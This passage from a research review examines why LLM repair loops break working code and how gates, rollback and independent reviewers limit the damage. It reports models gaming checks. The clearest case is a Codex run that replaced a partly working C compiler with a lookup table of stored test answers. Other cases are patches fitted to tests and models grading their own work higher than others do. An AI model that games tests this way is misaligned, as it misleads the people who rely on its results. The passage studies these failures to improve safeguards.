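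The method is limited as evidence about fixing flaws because the models were carrying out large, requested reorganizations rather than fixing reported flaws. A round trip also can't show which of its two edits caused an error. In about one step in six, a model did only part of what the instructions asked, which probably made the edit easier to undo and inflated its score. Models have also improved quickly, with the final score rising from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which is 16 months newer.

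### Revising for a critic

Laban and colleagues gave their models no criticism between edits. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested a critique loop on longer work. A writer model finds a dataset, analyzes it and writes a short paper. A separate program runs the analysis, and a grader model scores the project on 26 points and comments on each. The writer then revises the project, for two revisions in all. Seven recent models took both roles in every combination, for 147 runs.

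The average score rose from 59% to 76%, with the first revision adding 13 points and the second adding five. Much of the gain came from improving weak first drafts. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 46 points as a writer, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 gained three. About half of the change from round to round was within the grader's own inconsistency, so the smaller gains may not reflect real improvement.

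Writers also improved without any feedback. Leaving out Haiku 4.5, projects revised with feedback averaged 78% when graded by other models, and those revised with the same extra time but no feedback averaged 74%. On a more objective check, whether the analysis ran and produced a finished paper, 73% of first drafts succeeded, compared with 79% after revision with feedback and 80% after revision without it. The feedback therefore seems to have improved the scores slightly without making the projects more likely to run.

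Some working projects also stopped working. Of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 21 projects, 17 ran at the start and only 12 at the end, so its revisions must have broken at least five. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's number of running projects rose from 11 to 20. Models scored their own final projects about nine points higher than other models did, similar to the inflated scores in Jane Pan and colleagues' essay experiment. Unlike in the last round with GPT-3.5, average quality did not fall here, at least according to the AI graders, but two revisions are too few to tell whether it would have fallen later.

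*Seq@K* (2026) examined how models respond to successive rounds of feedback and found that many revisions satisfied every request but broke a requirement the previous version had met.

Critics can judge mathematical proofs more reliably, and repeated revision has sometimes improved them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to find faults in its own proofs. On difficult competition problems, its proofs kept improving as the limit on attempts rose from one to eight. But *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that a revision may fix one error but introduce others, and that these can build up over many rounds. It also found that the starting proof mattered a lot. Some wrong proofs usually needed only a few revisions, while others of the same theorem were rarely corrected within 32.

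*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) reports repairs and damage separately. The task was to translate ordinary statements into formal logic. A theorem prover and other automatic checks guided the revisions, and people judged a sample of the translations before and after revision. The table shows percentages of all sampled problems.

| Material | Correct before | Fixed | Broken | Correct after |
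|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet (mathematics) | 52 | 8 | 0 | 60 |
| miniF2F (mathematics) | 60 | 16 | 0 | 76 |
| e-SNLI (everyday sentences) | 44 | 16 | 8 | 52 |

Revision broke none of the sampled mathematical translations, but it spoiled 8 of every 44 correct translations of everyday sentences (about 18%). In the larger set of everyday sentences, the third round of revision corrected nothing and spoiled some correct translations, which lowered the share that kept the original meaning from 64% to 63%. The prover's results did not get worse, but a prover can confirm only that a formula follows from others, not that it means the same as the original sentence.

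## Is the cause the narrow complaint or missing knowledge?

A model that breaks working code may have lacked information about what depended on the lines it changed. Or it may have had enough information to do better, but nothing in the repair loop prompted it to check beyond the failing test. More context would help in the first case and broader checks in the second.

If missing knowledge is the cause, many bad edits should change the wrong part and fail the visible check. If the narrow complaint is the cause, most bad edits should pass that check but fail elsewhere, and a revision loop should sometimes discard a better version for a worse one that scores higher.

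The two causes are hard to separate completely because a new test broadens the check and also gives the model information about the program.

### Features that work only on their own

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a small reader for data files to an operating system kernel. The agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and they could use the tests to revise their work many times. They ran on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

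Each visible test exercised one feature, while the held-out tests combined several. For a database, the visible tests checked separately whether the program could join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test could ask for all of this in one query. The specification already required such combinations, so a program that followed it would pass both sets. The study measures the difference, which it calls the reward hacking gap:

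Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but the gap grew with the size of the task. In the worst runs, measured by the gap that only one run in ten exceeded, it rose by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' own solution, according to the paper's abstract, or by about 27 according to its detailed results. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst-case gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

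Zhao and colleagues treat any gap above zero as reward hacking, but the gap alone can't show why a program failed. Tests that combine features are harder to pass, so honest mistakes would also produce a gap. If each of three features works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs all three will pass about 73% of the time.

But this effect is small when the features are reliable. If each works 99% of the time, the combined test should still pass 97% of the time. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, so its features must have worked mainly when used alone. The agent had written separate code for each kind of request, with no shared record of which columns a joined table contained. Failures like this were much more common than deliberate exploits. An agent might build such a program because nothing rewarded a better design, or because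 it couldn't produce one.

The researchers tried to separate these possibilities by adding combined tests to the visible set. If the agents could make the features work together but had no reason to, the gap should have closed. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but barely moved on several others, which suggests that those combinations were hard to build. It grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, where the researchers think the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands in closely connected code.

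The database result is weak evidence that narrow checks are the cause. That task had only 11 held-out tests, so a change of 26 points is about three tests. A gap can also shrink without the program improving, because harder visible tests lower the visible score. Weaker models had larger gaps despite almost identical visible scores, so ability clearly matters too.

### A compiler that looked up the answers

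One run is much harder to explain by lack of ability. Codex had to write a compiler for the language C, which is a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

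Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table instead because it had a higher visible score, so R̂ rose from 53% to 97% while the best available estimate of R fell from 43% to zero.

Claude Opus 4.6 built another C compiler using a standard collection of more than 900 valid C programs as tests, and the compiler passed them all. On *SpecBench*, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs, such as one that defined the same variable twice, which the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. A model that can write a working C compiler almost certainly has knowledge of this rule, so the more likely cause is that no test had required the compiler to reject a program. About half of the held-out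 tests came from the same collection used to develop the compiler, so entirely new tests might have revealed a larger gap.

If loops optimize for the visible check, more rounds should also widen the gap. In *SpecBench*, extra rounds did not reliably close it, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier study by the same team, included with the paper, found a steadier trend when agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each piece on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a full AI model that used it. The success rate was 26.4 points higher on the visible score than on the hidden one after ten steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100. However, making one part of a program faster often has little effect on the whole, so many of these edits may have been real improvements to the code that barely affected training speed.

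### Patches for six vulnerabilities

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports results from the study of security patches by Mierczuk and colleagues. They expected more than 67% of patches to succeed, which they strictly defined as a complete fix with no side effects.

ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches for each of six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, in software that included Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Fixing each vulnerability required changes in several files, functions or code paths. The researchers used nine sets of instructions per vulnerability, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Of the 6,480 patches, they excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

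| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left it unfixed without adding a new one | About 49% |
| Added a new vulnerability, whether or not the old one was fixed | 4.5% |

1Password combines the last two rows into a single figure of 53.9%. The 4.5% for new vulnerabilities comes from flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a critical blog post that quotes the original paper. Subtracting it leaves about 49% for patches that only failed to fix the flaw. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* describes the models as more likely to leave or create an opening for attackers than to close one. This is accurate, but readers could easily miss that unfixed vulnerabilities outnumbered new ones by about 11 to 1.

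The 4.5% is not directly comparable to Li and Paxson's 5% for human security fixes, because their figure covered new errors of any kind, in patches that projects had already accepted. Changes to other behavior are a better measure of the models' side effects. About 44% of the patches that fixed the vulnerability without adding another also changed other behavior. Some altered how the program interpreted expressions, and others blocked valid inputs along with malicious ones.

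### Blocking the attack and leaving the cause

More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, attackers could get the program to evaluate an expression that ran their commands. Both models often escaped certain characters in the user's input so that the program would treat them as ordinary text. That may stop the attack in the report, but another input might still get through. A proper fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run such commands.

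If the fully clean patches were fragile as often as the others, at most about 17% of all patches removed the cause and changed nothing else. The models had an example of the attack to work from, and a patch that blocks that example looks successful. This fits the view that models optimize for the complaint. But a model might instead have escaped the characters because it lacked knowledge of the restricted evaluator.

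Tests that varied the guidance given to the models help separate these explanations. When the models received only carefully checked information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, 31% of their patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information about the cause or the fix was wrong. These two figures make the fairest comparison, because the overall figure of 26% includes some of the runs with wrong information. Accurate guidance roughly doubled the success rate, which is strong evidence that knowledge matters.

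Yet 69% of patches failed the strict test even when the guidance was right. A correct diagnosis doesn't cover everything that depends on the code, so some of these failures could still come from missing knowledge. But the models had been told what was wrong and roughly how to fix it, so ignorance of the cause can't explain most of them. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* likewise reports that richer instructions improved the results but didn't eliminate new security risks.

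### How far to trust the 1Password figures

The study's sample is a serious limit because it is small and unrepresentative. The researchers generated thousands of patches, but for only six vulnerabilities, and success rates varied considerably among them. They also picked these vulnerabilities because the fixes were complex, so a company whose reports mostly concern simple flaws could expect better results.

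Flyingpenguin objects that the grading system, by the paper's own account, missed most of the defects it was supposed to catch, which would make the exact percentages unreliable. But if missed defects were the main problem, the researchers would have counted too many patches as clean, and the true success rate would be below 26%.

In its October update, 1Password acknowledges other feedback that its constraints may have limited what patching tools could produce. The tests used default tool settings and cost limits, and an average attempt, including validation, cost $2.11 with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. The company says stronger verification would be useful to study next. If it raised the success rate without any new guidance, that would be good evidence that weak checks were part of the problem.

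CyberScoop notes that the study also left out the more capable security models that Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving to selected organizations. The results are therefore best read as a warning about hard vulnerabilities and limited effort, not as a measure of how often the best current systems fail.

### Predicting fixes and regressions

Researchers can also ask a model what it expects an edit to break. If it correctly names the behaviors and makes the edit anyway, it has the knowledge but not enough reason to use it. If it can't name them, it lacks the knowledge.

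*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) collected such predictions from an agent that repeatedly edited a second agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools and memory around its model. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4, which did not change. Over ten rounds, the second agent's success rate on 89 command-line tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. With each edit, the first agent listed the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break, and the researchers compared these lists with the next round's results.

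In the table, precision is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes the agent predicted. The random figures show what guessing among all 89 tasks would have achieved.

| Prediction | Precision | Random precision | Recall | Random recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edit would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

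The agent predicted about half of the fixes but only one in nine regressions, which Lin and colleagues call "regression blindness". Its predictions were about five times as good as chance for fixes and about twice as good for regressions.

Part of the difference comes from how they defined chance. An edit can only fix a failing task or break a working one, and the agent knew which tasks were which. Their random precision implies about six fixes and five regressions per round. If a quarter of the tasks were failing at any time, as the success rates suggest, random guesses would have been right about 26% of the time for fixes, picking from the 22 or so failing tasks, and about 7% of the time for regressions, picking from the 67 working ones. These figures are rough because the agent attempted each task more than once and succeeded at some only part of the time, but they suggest that it was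 only modestly better than chance at predicting either fixes or regressions.

The researchers explicitly asked the agent to look for regressions, but it failed to foresee eight out of nine. This points to missing knowledge, since a narrow complaint can't explain why the agent would predict regressions so badly when asked. Some regressions may also have been impossible to predict, either because a task failed by chance or because edits interfered with one another. Adding only the new memory to the original harness raised success on the 30 hardest tasks from 51.7% to 63.3%, but adding all the edits together raised it to only 53.3%.

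### Doing too much

If the narrow complaint were the cause, a model should make only the changes needed to resolve it. Models sometimes do far more than necessary, which is called over-repair. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (*From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, 2025) found several examples when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model, on 200 regressions from real Java and Python projects.

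One program decoded messages that reported a device's position. The correct fix was a single check that at least two bytes of the message remained before the program read a two-byte status code. GPT-4o added six checks in four places where the program read data. Three were unnecessary because the data they tested for is always present in a valid message. Another made the program skip a four-byte time value if the message was too short to contain it. With two or three bytes left, the program would skip the time but then read some of its bytes as the status, and record a wrong position as a result. The patch passed every test because none covered a message cut off at that point.

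The original program would probably have stopped with an error on such a message, so by the strict definition the patch caused no disruption. But a wrong position is harder to notice than an error. The extra checks look like those of a programmer who doesn't know which data might be missing and so guards against everything. Better tests could have caught the mistake, but knowledge of the message format would have made most of the checks unnecessary.

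Over-repair was the least common of the four types of failure that Ho and colleagues identified in a sample of 59:

| Type of failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 26 | A test's name mentioned an unclosed input, so GPT-4o changed how the program closed its input, but the fault was in its output |
| Weak tests | 14 | GPT-4o deleted a faulty block of code that no test ran |
| Fix out of reach | 12 | GPT-4o invented classes because it could not see the project's own |
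| Over-repair | 7 | GPT-4o added six checks where one was enough |

Almost two-thirds of the sample were wrong diagnoses or fixes that were out of reach, and both suggest missing knowledge. Newer models may over-repair less often, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra changed fewer lines than developers did on the same issues.

### What more context achieved

The same study tested the effect of extra knowledge. GPT-4o correctly repaired 24 of the 200 bugs when it received the faulty function and the failing tests and could revise its patch if tests failed. It repaired 39 when it also received the earlier change that had introduced each bug. The code of that change helped more than the developer's description of it.

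More context also led to smaller edits in some cases. For a bug in software that reads data files, GPT-4o found a working fix whether or not it was given the earlier change. Without that context, its patch also edited similar-looking code unrelated to the bug.

The extra context helped GPT-4o find more correct repairs, but it did not reduce the number of wrong patches that passed the tests, which was 65 without the context and 68 with it.

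In one of these cases, GPT-4o undid an earlier fix even though the relevant code was in its context. A developer had changed a library for reading ZIP archives so that it skipped any entry with a listed size of zero, to prevent errors with certain files. But some valid archives give the size later, so the library read only one of six entries in a test. GPT-4o correctly identified the cause and removed the check. All six entries became readable and the tests passed, but the patch did nothing about the errors the check was meant to prevent. The developers instead kept the check and made it more precise. Since the model already had the relevant code, a test for the original problem would have helped more than additional context.

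Some faults are hard to repair because the necessary knowledge lies elsewhere in the program. In another project, a developer changed a function so that it escaped percent signs. A separate function still indicated that percent signs needed escaping, so other code escaped them again. The changed function was correct on its own, and nobody had edited the separate one. When the methods that Ho and colleagues tested were given the earlier changes, they collectively repaired 8 of 50 faults like this, compared with 35 of 139 faults within the code that a developer had changed.

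### A taxonomy of repair errors

More recent models also misdiagnose bugs. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair bugs from a standard collection of Java projects. They examined 812 of the repairs by hand and found faults in 590 (72.7%).

| What was wrong | Repairs | Share of faulty repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code that had not caused the bug | 271 | 45.9% |
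| Changed relevant code but took the wrong approach | 109 | 18.5% |
| Produced code that would not compile | 90 | 15.3% |
| Fixed only part of the bug | 52 | 8.8% |
| Used a wrong condition | 20 | 3.4% |
| Misused an existing function | 15 | 2.5% |
| Added unnecessary conditions | 14 | 2.4% |
| Fitted the patch to the test | 12 | 2.0% |
| Other | 7 | 1.2% |

Patches fitted to a test were rare. One was for a program that crashed when copying an empty series of data. The developers rewrote the copying code, while Claude only added a special case for empty series. But many of the patches that would not compile referred to things that didn't exist in the project. One used `removeGlobal`, while the developers' fix had introduced a variable named `removeGlobals` outside the code that the model could see.

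The taxonomy is weaker evidence for missing knowledge than it first appears. The models answered once, without tools or any chance to revise after a failed test, so the process did not select for patches that passed. They also saw only the faulty functions and some tests. An agent that could search the project would probably avoid many of the mistakes.

Cai and colleagues' categories describe what was wrong with a patch, but not always why. A model that changed the wrong code, like the person who wrote the patch that only removed the SCTP crash, might have misunderstood the fault or aimed only to stop the symptom.

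Better information seems to have helped. When GPT-5 received only the faulty functions, 26.3% of its patches passed the developers' tests. This rose to 55.9% when it also received the tests that exposed the bug and had to work out which lines of code those tests would run. The improvement could come from the extra information, the more careful reasoning the task required, or both.

About 16% of the faulty repairs, or roughly 97, passed all the developers' tests. At most 12 of these were fitted to a test, so most of the errors the tests missed were of other kinds. The sample also contained 222 correct repairs, so a loop that accepted any passing patch would reject most of the faulty repairs, but about 30% of the patches it kept would be wrong.

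### Which cause fits which case

For each case, it helps to ask what would most likely have prevented the error if everything else had stayed the same.

| Case | What would probably have helped | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looked up stored answers | Tests on new programs | Narrow check |
| Compiler that accepted invalid programs | Tests with invalid programs | Narrow check |
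| ZIP check removed after causing a regression | A test for the original problem | Narrow check |
| Database features that failed together | Combined tests, and perhaps greater skill | Mostly narrow check |
| Characters escaped in Spring AI | More varied attacks, or knowledge of the safer evaluator | Either |
| Six checks where one was enough | Knowledge of the message format | Missing knowledge |
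| Classes that did not exist | Access to the rest of the project | Missing knowledge |
| Regressions that the agent did not predict | Knowledge of how edits affect other tasks | Missing knowledge |

Both causes often contribute, and which matters more depends on when researchers count the errors. Most bad first patches seem to come from a poor understanding of the fault or the surrounding code, and ordinary tests catch many of them. The errors that remain after a repair loop are the ones its checks don't cover, whether the model made them through ignorance or by taking a shortcut. Longer searches can also make shortcuts more common, as when Codex replaced a partly working compiler with a lookup table.

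## Can gates, rollback and independent reviewers prevent the damage?

A repair loop can include safeguards at several points: before the model edits, when it submits a patch, and when the loop decides to stop. Gao and colleagues combined several of them in one procedure:

1. Run the tests on the current program. Label the report with a hash of the code, a short string that changes if anyone edits even one character.
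2. Before each revision, compare the label with the current code. If they don't match, the report describes an older version, so run the tests again.
3. Let the model choose whether to leave the program alone, submit a patch, or give up and pass the problem on.
4. Test the patch. If it fails, keep the current program or restore the last version that passed.
5. Before finishing, run the checks again on the version that the loop is about to deliver.

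They first worked out how much damage these steps would have prevented in their earlier single-revision experiment. Across all kinds of feedback, the 7B model had broken 19 correct functions and the 14B model had broken 69. Rejecting outdated reports would have saved 12 of the 7B model's functions and 34 of the 14B model's. Treating a reply without code as "no change" would have saved another five and two, respectively. The 14B model broke its remaining 33 functions without any outdated report. The gate in step 4 would have prevented 86 of the 88 failures by itself, although its tests came from the same collection as the hidden tests.

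Instructions that present leaving code alone as an acceptable result have little effect on how well agents fix ordinary bugs. In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 72.5% of ordinary bugs with this option and 72.0% without it. Results worsened only on half-fixed code, which agents became too willing to leave as it was.

### A trial of the guarded loop

Old recordings can't show what a model does after a gate rejects its patch, so Gao and colleagues also ran the guarded loop live. They used Qwen2.5-7B and the same 27 functions, with five attempts from a correct version and five from an incorrect one. Each attempt had up to three steps. The comparison loop ran the same tests but kept every readable patch, even if it failed them.

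| Outcome | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Incorrect programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Correct work accepted as finished | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
| Incorrect work accepted as finished | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |

The guard did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance, which was to reduce the amount of incorrect work accepted as finished without lowering the amount of correct work accepted by more than five percentage points. The unguarded loop had accepted only one incorrect program, so there was almost nothing to reduce. Accepted correct work fell by 3.0 points, but the true fall could plausibly have been as large as 8.5. Even the drop from 13 broken programs to none is uncertain, because all 13 came from three functions.

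On these numbers, the guard saved 13 correct programs and lost seven repairs. If the same rates held elsewhere, it would leave more programs correct whenever the share already correct exceeded

7 / (7 + 13) = 35%

A loop that begins with a failing test starts below this level and should rise above it once the easy bugs are gone. A lenient gate in the first round and a strict one afterwards might therefore make sense, though the study did not test this. The lost repairs may be due to the gate discarding partial fixes that a second edit could have completed.

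### Deciding when to stop

A loop also needs a rule for accepting work as finished. Gao and colleagues applied several such rules to their 900 recorded runs, in which the model had to revise each function three times. Each rule accepted the first version that satisfied it and rejected the run if none did.

| Who or what had to approve | Runs accepted (%) | Accepted work that was wrong (%) | Runs ending in correct, accepted work (%) | Average revisions |
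|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 99.8 | 29.5 | 70.3 | 1.03 |
| The model and the visible tests | 79.7 | 2.4 | 77.8 | 1.55 |
| A larger model | 79.4 | 4.6 | 75.8 | 1.52 |
| The model and additional tests | 77.8 | 0 | 77.8 | 1.56 |
| A larger model and additional tests, with current reports only | 38.4 | 0 | 38.4 | 2.27 |

When the model judged for itself when to stop revising, 29.5% of the work it accepted was wrong. Requiring the visible tests to pass as well cut this to 2.4%. It also produced more correct work, because the loop continued to a later revision instead of stopping at a wrong one. The strictest rule accepted no wrong work but rejected about half of the correct work.

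The zero error counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers counted work as correct only if it passed the additional tests, so a rule requiring those tests already enforced part of that definition. The sample was also only 30 functions, so finding no errors is consistent with a true error rate as high as 9.5%.

### Trials on real projects

Gao and colleagues then tried the guard on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects. They ran each of four models 288 times, using the guard in half of those runs. An agent could take at most 15 actions, such as searching, editing or testing.

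The trials were inconclusive because only 27 of the 1,152 runs ended with a patch that the loop accepted. Most runs used up their actions instead. With one model, the unguarded loop accepted five patches, four of them wrong, and the guarded loop accepted none. With another, the guarded loop accepted six wrong patches because the gate's own tests let them through, while the unguarded loop accepted none. A guard can't help much if the model rarely finishes a repair, and these models were far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

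### Listing what must survive

A gate protects only the behavior it checks, so writing a preservation list of what an edit must leave unchanged can help. For the calendar program, the list would include how it handles the year 2000.

Some systems build these lists automatically. *SkillScriptBench* (2026) has a model compare existing scripts with their requirements, and anything that already meets a requirement becomes a constraint on later edits. *WebWorld* (2026), which repairs web pages, replays its list of working behaviors in a browser before it accepts a change. Without this step, it scored 3.3 points lower on its benchmark.

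A list can also help an agent resist a mistaken complaint. In one session from *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), a simulated user wrongly said that some cookie-handling code didn't seem right. The standard agent apologized, rewrote the code and broke three of 153 hidden tests. An agent that had recorded what the code did and which test confirmed it kept all 153 passing. This protection wasn't reliable. The paper also describes an agent that rewrote a module after another complaint and lost five of the six goals it had met.

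The list of behaviors to preserve has to be specific. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes an AI verifier choosing between possible edits to code that handled web addresses. It favored an edit that kept the correct error for unsupported addresses, but missed that this edit would reject valid GitHub addresses without a ".git" ending. When the verifier had to score each option against explicit criteria for what to preserve, it chose to test the reported cases before editing anything.

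Even a specific check on a document may miss an error in meaning. *PatchWrite* (2026) accepts an edit to an AI-drafted paper only if the paper still compiles and its evidence checks pass. One edit passed even though it cited the source for the paper's method in a sentence about the results, because the check could confirm only that the source existed.

### Which tests to rerun

Large projects may have too many tests to run after every edit. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave an agent a map of the tests most likely to break. Their tool builds the map by tracing function calls, file imports and the tests that use each function or file. The agent looks up the files it has changed, runs the listed tests and fixes any failures before submitting. The researchers tried this on 100 issues with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model.

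| Instructions | Existing tests broken | Patches that broke at least one | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 26 of 86 | 31 |
| Write tests first | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 25 of 75 | 31 |
| Write tests first, with the map | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) | 25 of 74 | 29 |

The share of broken tests fell by 70% with the map, but the number of damaging patches hardly changed. Two issues account for 390 of the 407 tests saved. On one, the agent broke 12 tests instead of 322. On the other, it avoided breaking 80 by not writing a patch. The increase under the "write tests first" instructions also came mainly from a few patches that broke many tests. The map may well help, but these results are weak evidence that it makes a typical patch safer.

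### Smaller edits and similar code

Asking for a smaller edit is an even simpler safeguard. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. When they added a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" to the instructions, a measure of unnecessary editing fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, across 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of repairs that passed the tests also rose by 2.3 percentage points.

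A loop can also trim a patch after the model has written it. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, agents that audited their own patches found about a third of the unneeded code. A method that removed code and reran the agent's tests and the project's regression tests found about two thirds, but was more likely to remove code the patch needed.

However, small patches can be incomplete, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately used only bugs with small fixes. A fix in one place may leave the same flaw elsewhere, as when the Linux permissions fix missed one file system. The loop can search the project for code that resembles the original fault and test each match. Telling a model to change as little as possible might discourage it from doing this.

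Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Well Begun is Half Done* that 54% and 60% of vulnerabilities in two large collections needed changes in at least two separate places. Their repair tool, LoopRepair, therefore has a model predict which lines need to change before it writes a patch, though it looks only within one function rather than across the whole project. Removing this prediction step lowered correct repairs from 15 to 13 out of 40, a difference that could easily be chance.

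### Discarding patches that add a vulnerability

LoopRepair also filters out some harmful patches. In each round, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, writes five candidates, and the tool runs a known attack against each. If one stops the attack, the loop ends. Otherwise, the tool checks for each patch whether the attack still causes the same type of failure at the same point in the program. It treats any difference as a sign of a new vulnerability and discards the patch. It then ranks the remaining patches by how much of the code that handles the attacker's input is executed, and revises the best one.

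The tool stopped the known attack for 27 of 40 vulnerabilities, and reviewers judged 15 of those patches correct. Without the selection step, it stopped the attack for 19, and reviewers judged seven patches correct. Most of the gain probably came from the ranking, not the filter. When Ye and colleagues replaced the ranking measure with each of three others and kept the rest of the tool the same, it produced only seven or eight correct patches.

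The filter also applies only to patches that fail to stop the attack, which leaves a large gap. A patch that stops the attack ends the loop, even if it adds a vulnerability that the attack doesn't trigger. The tool generates extra attacks to reduce this risk, but 12 of its 27 successful patches were still incorrect. Half of the 27 patches took less than 15 minutes, and the average cost per patch was about seven cents.

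### Restarting from a good version

Rollback limits the damage from a bad edit and can also help with the next repair. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) tested three models on repairing 42 programs that had become unsafe during repeated revision. After six rounds under the same acceptance rule, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the current, failing code, compared with one when they edited the original version, which had been correct.

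This resembles İşcan's result that small models solved more problems by starting afresh than by looking at their own failed program. But going back to the original can discard useful work done since then, and it requires that the original was good. If the tests missed a fault in that version, rollback restores it.

### Why two reviewers help less than expected

Tests can't cover everything, so a loop may also ask two models to review each patch and accept it only if both approve. Suppose they accept incorrect patches at rates f₁ and f₂. Let A₁ equal 1 when the first reviewer accepts an incorrect patch and 0 when it rejects one, and define A₂ the same way for the second. Both accept only when A₁A₂ equals 1, so the chance of joint acceptance is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, D:

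P(both accept an incorrect patch) = f₁f₂ + D

D is zero if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and positive if they tend to miss the same faults. It depends on the correlation between their mistakes, φ:

D = φ × √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

In the earlier example, two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful edits would both miss 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.641, D is 0.641 × 0.16, or about 0.103, and they both miss about 14%. The second reviewer then catches less than a third of the harmful edits that the first one missed, compared with four fifths if their mistakes were unrelated.

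Gao and colleagues measured this correlation of 0.641 between the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, when each accepted 70% of all the programs it reviewed. They calculated it only among incorrect programs, because two reviewers that both accept correct programs would otherwise seem to share mistakes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.94, so the result in the example could be anywhere from about 5.5% to 19%. Each model accepted roughly a tenth of the incorrect programs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 1% of the incorrect programs would have been accepted by both models, but the actual share was about 7%.

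Choosing a reviewer from another company doesn't solve the problem by itself. DeepSeek-Coder's mistakes were almost uncorrelated with those of the larger Qwen model (0.021), but 24% of the work it accepted was wrong, compared with 4% for Qwen. At a higher acceptance rate of 75%, all three pairs of models shared mistakes more often than chance would predict. Requiring two approvals can also block more good work. If two reviewers each independently reject 10% of correct patches, together they reject 19%.

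### Current models as reviewers

Much stronger models also make poor reviewers of finished code. Cuadron and Gupta had each of ten models review 1,090 incorrect implementations, each paired with a correct one written by the same model for the same request. Reviewers didn't know which model had written the code, and they could write and run their own tests. The table shows results for four of the ten models.

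| Reviewer | Incorrect code accepted (%) | Correct code rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4 | 58.4 |

The Claude models approved most of the incorrect code, while the GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. Even if the two Claude models in the table made unrelated mistakes, both would approve about 68% of the incorrect code. The test was hard because another agent had already checked the incorrect code and submitted it as finished. But a reviewer in a real loop would face the same kind of code, which weakens Monperrus's case for replacing human reviewers with several agents.

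Having a different model review the code helps somewhat. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own incorrect code, compared with 37–52% of other models' incorrect code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of other models'.

### False alarms and cost

Outside checks can be useful even when they are crude or sometimes wrong. Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed, and repeated this after each unsuccessful repair. The share of errors repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, with little gain after the fourth. Telling the models once which tests had failed led to about as many repairs as three rounds of telling them only that verification had failed.

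They also tested false alarms by rejecting correct work at random. The code still worked after about 98% of the resulting unnecessary repair rounds. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half erased most of the check's benefit. In their main experiment, the outside check and its repair rounds added between 47 and 294 model calls to each chain of 20 requests.

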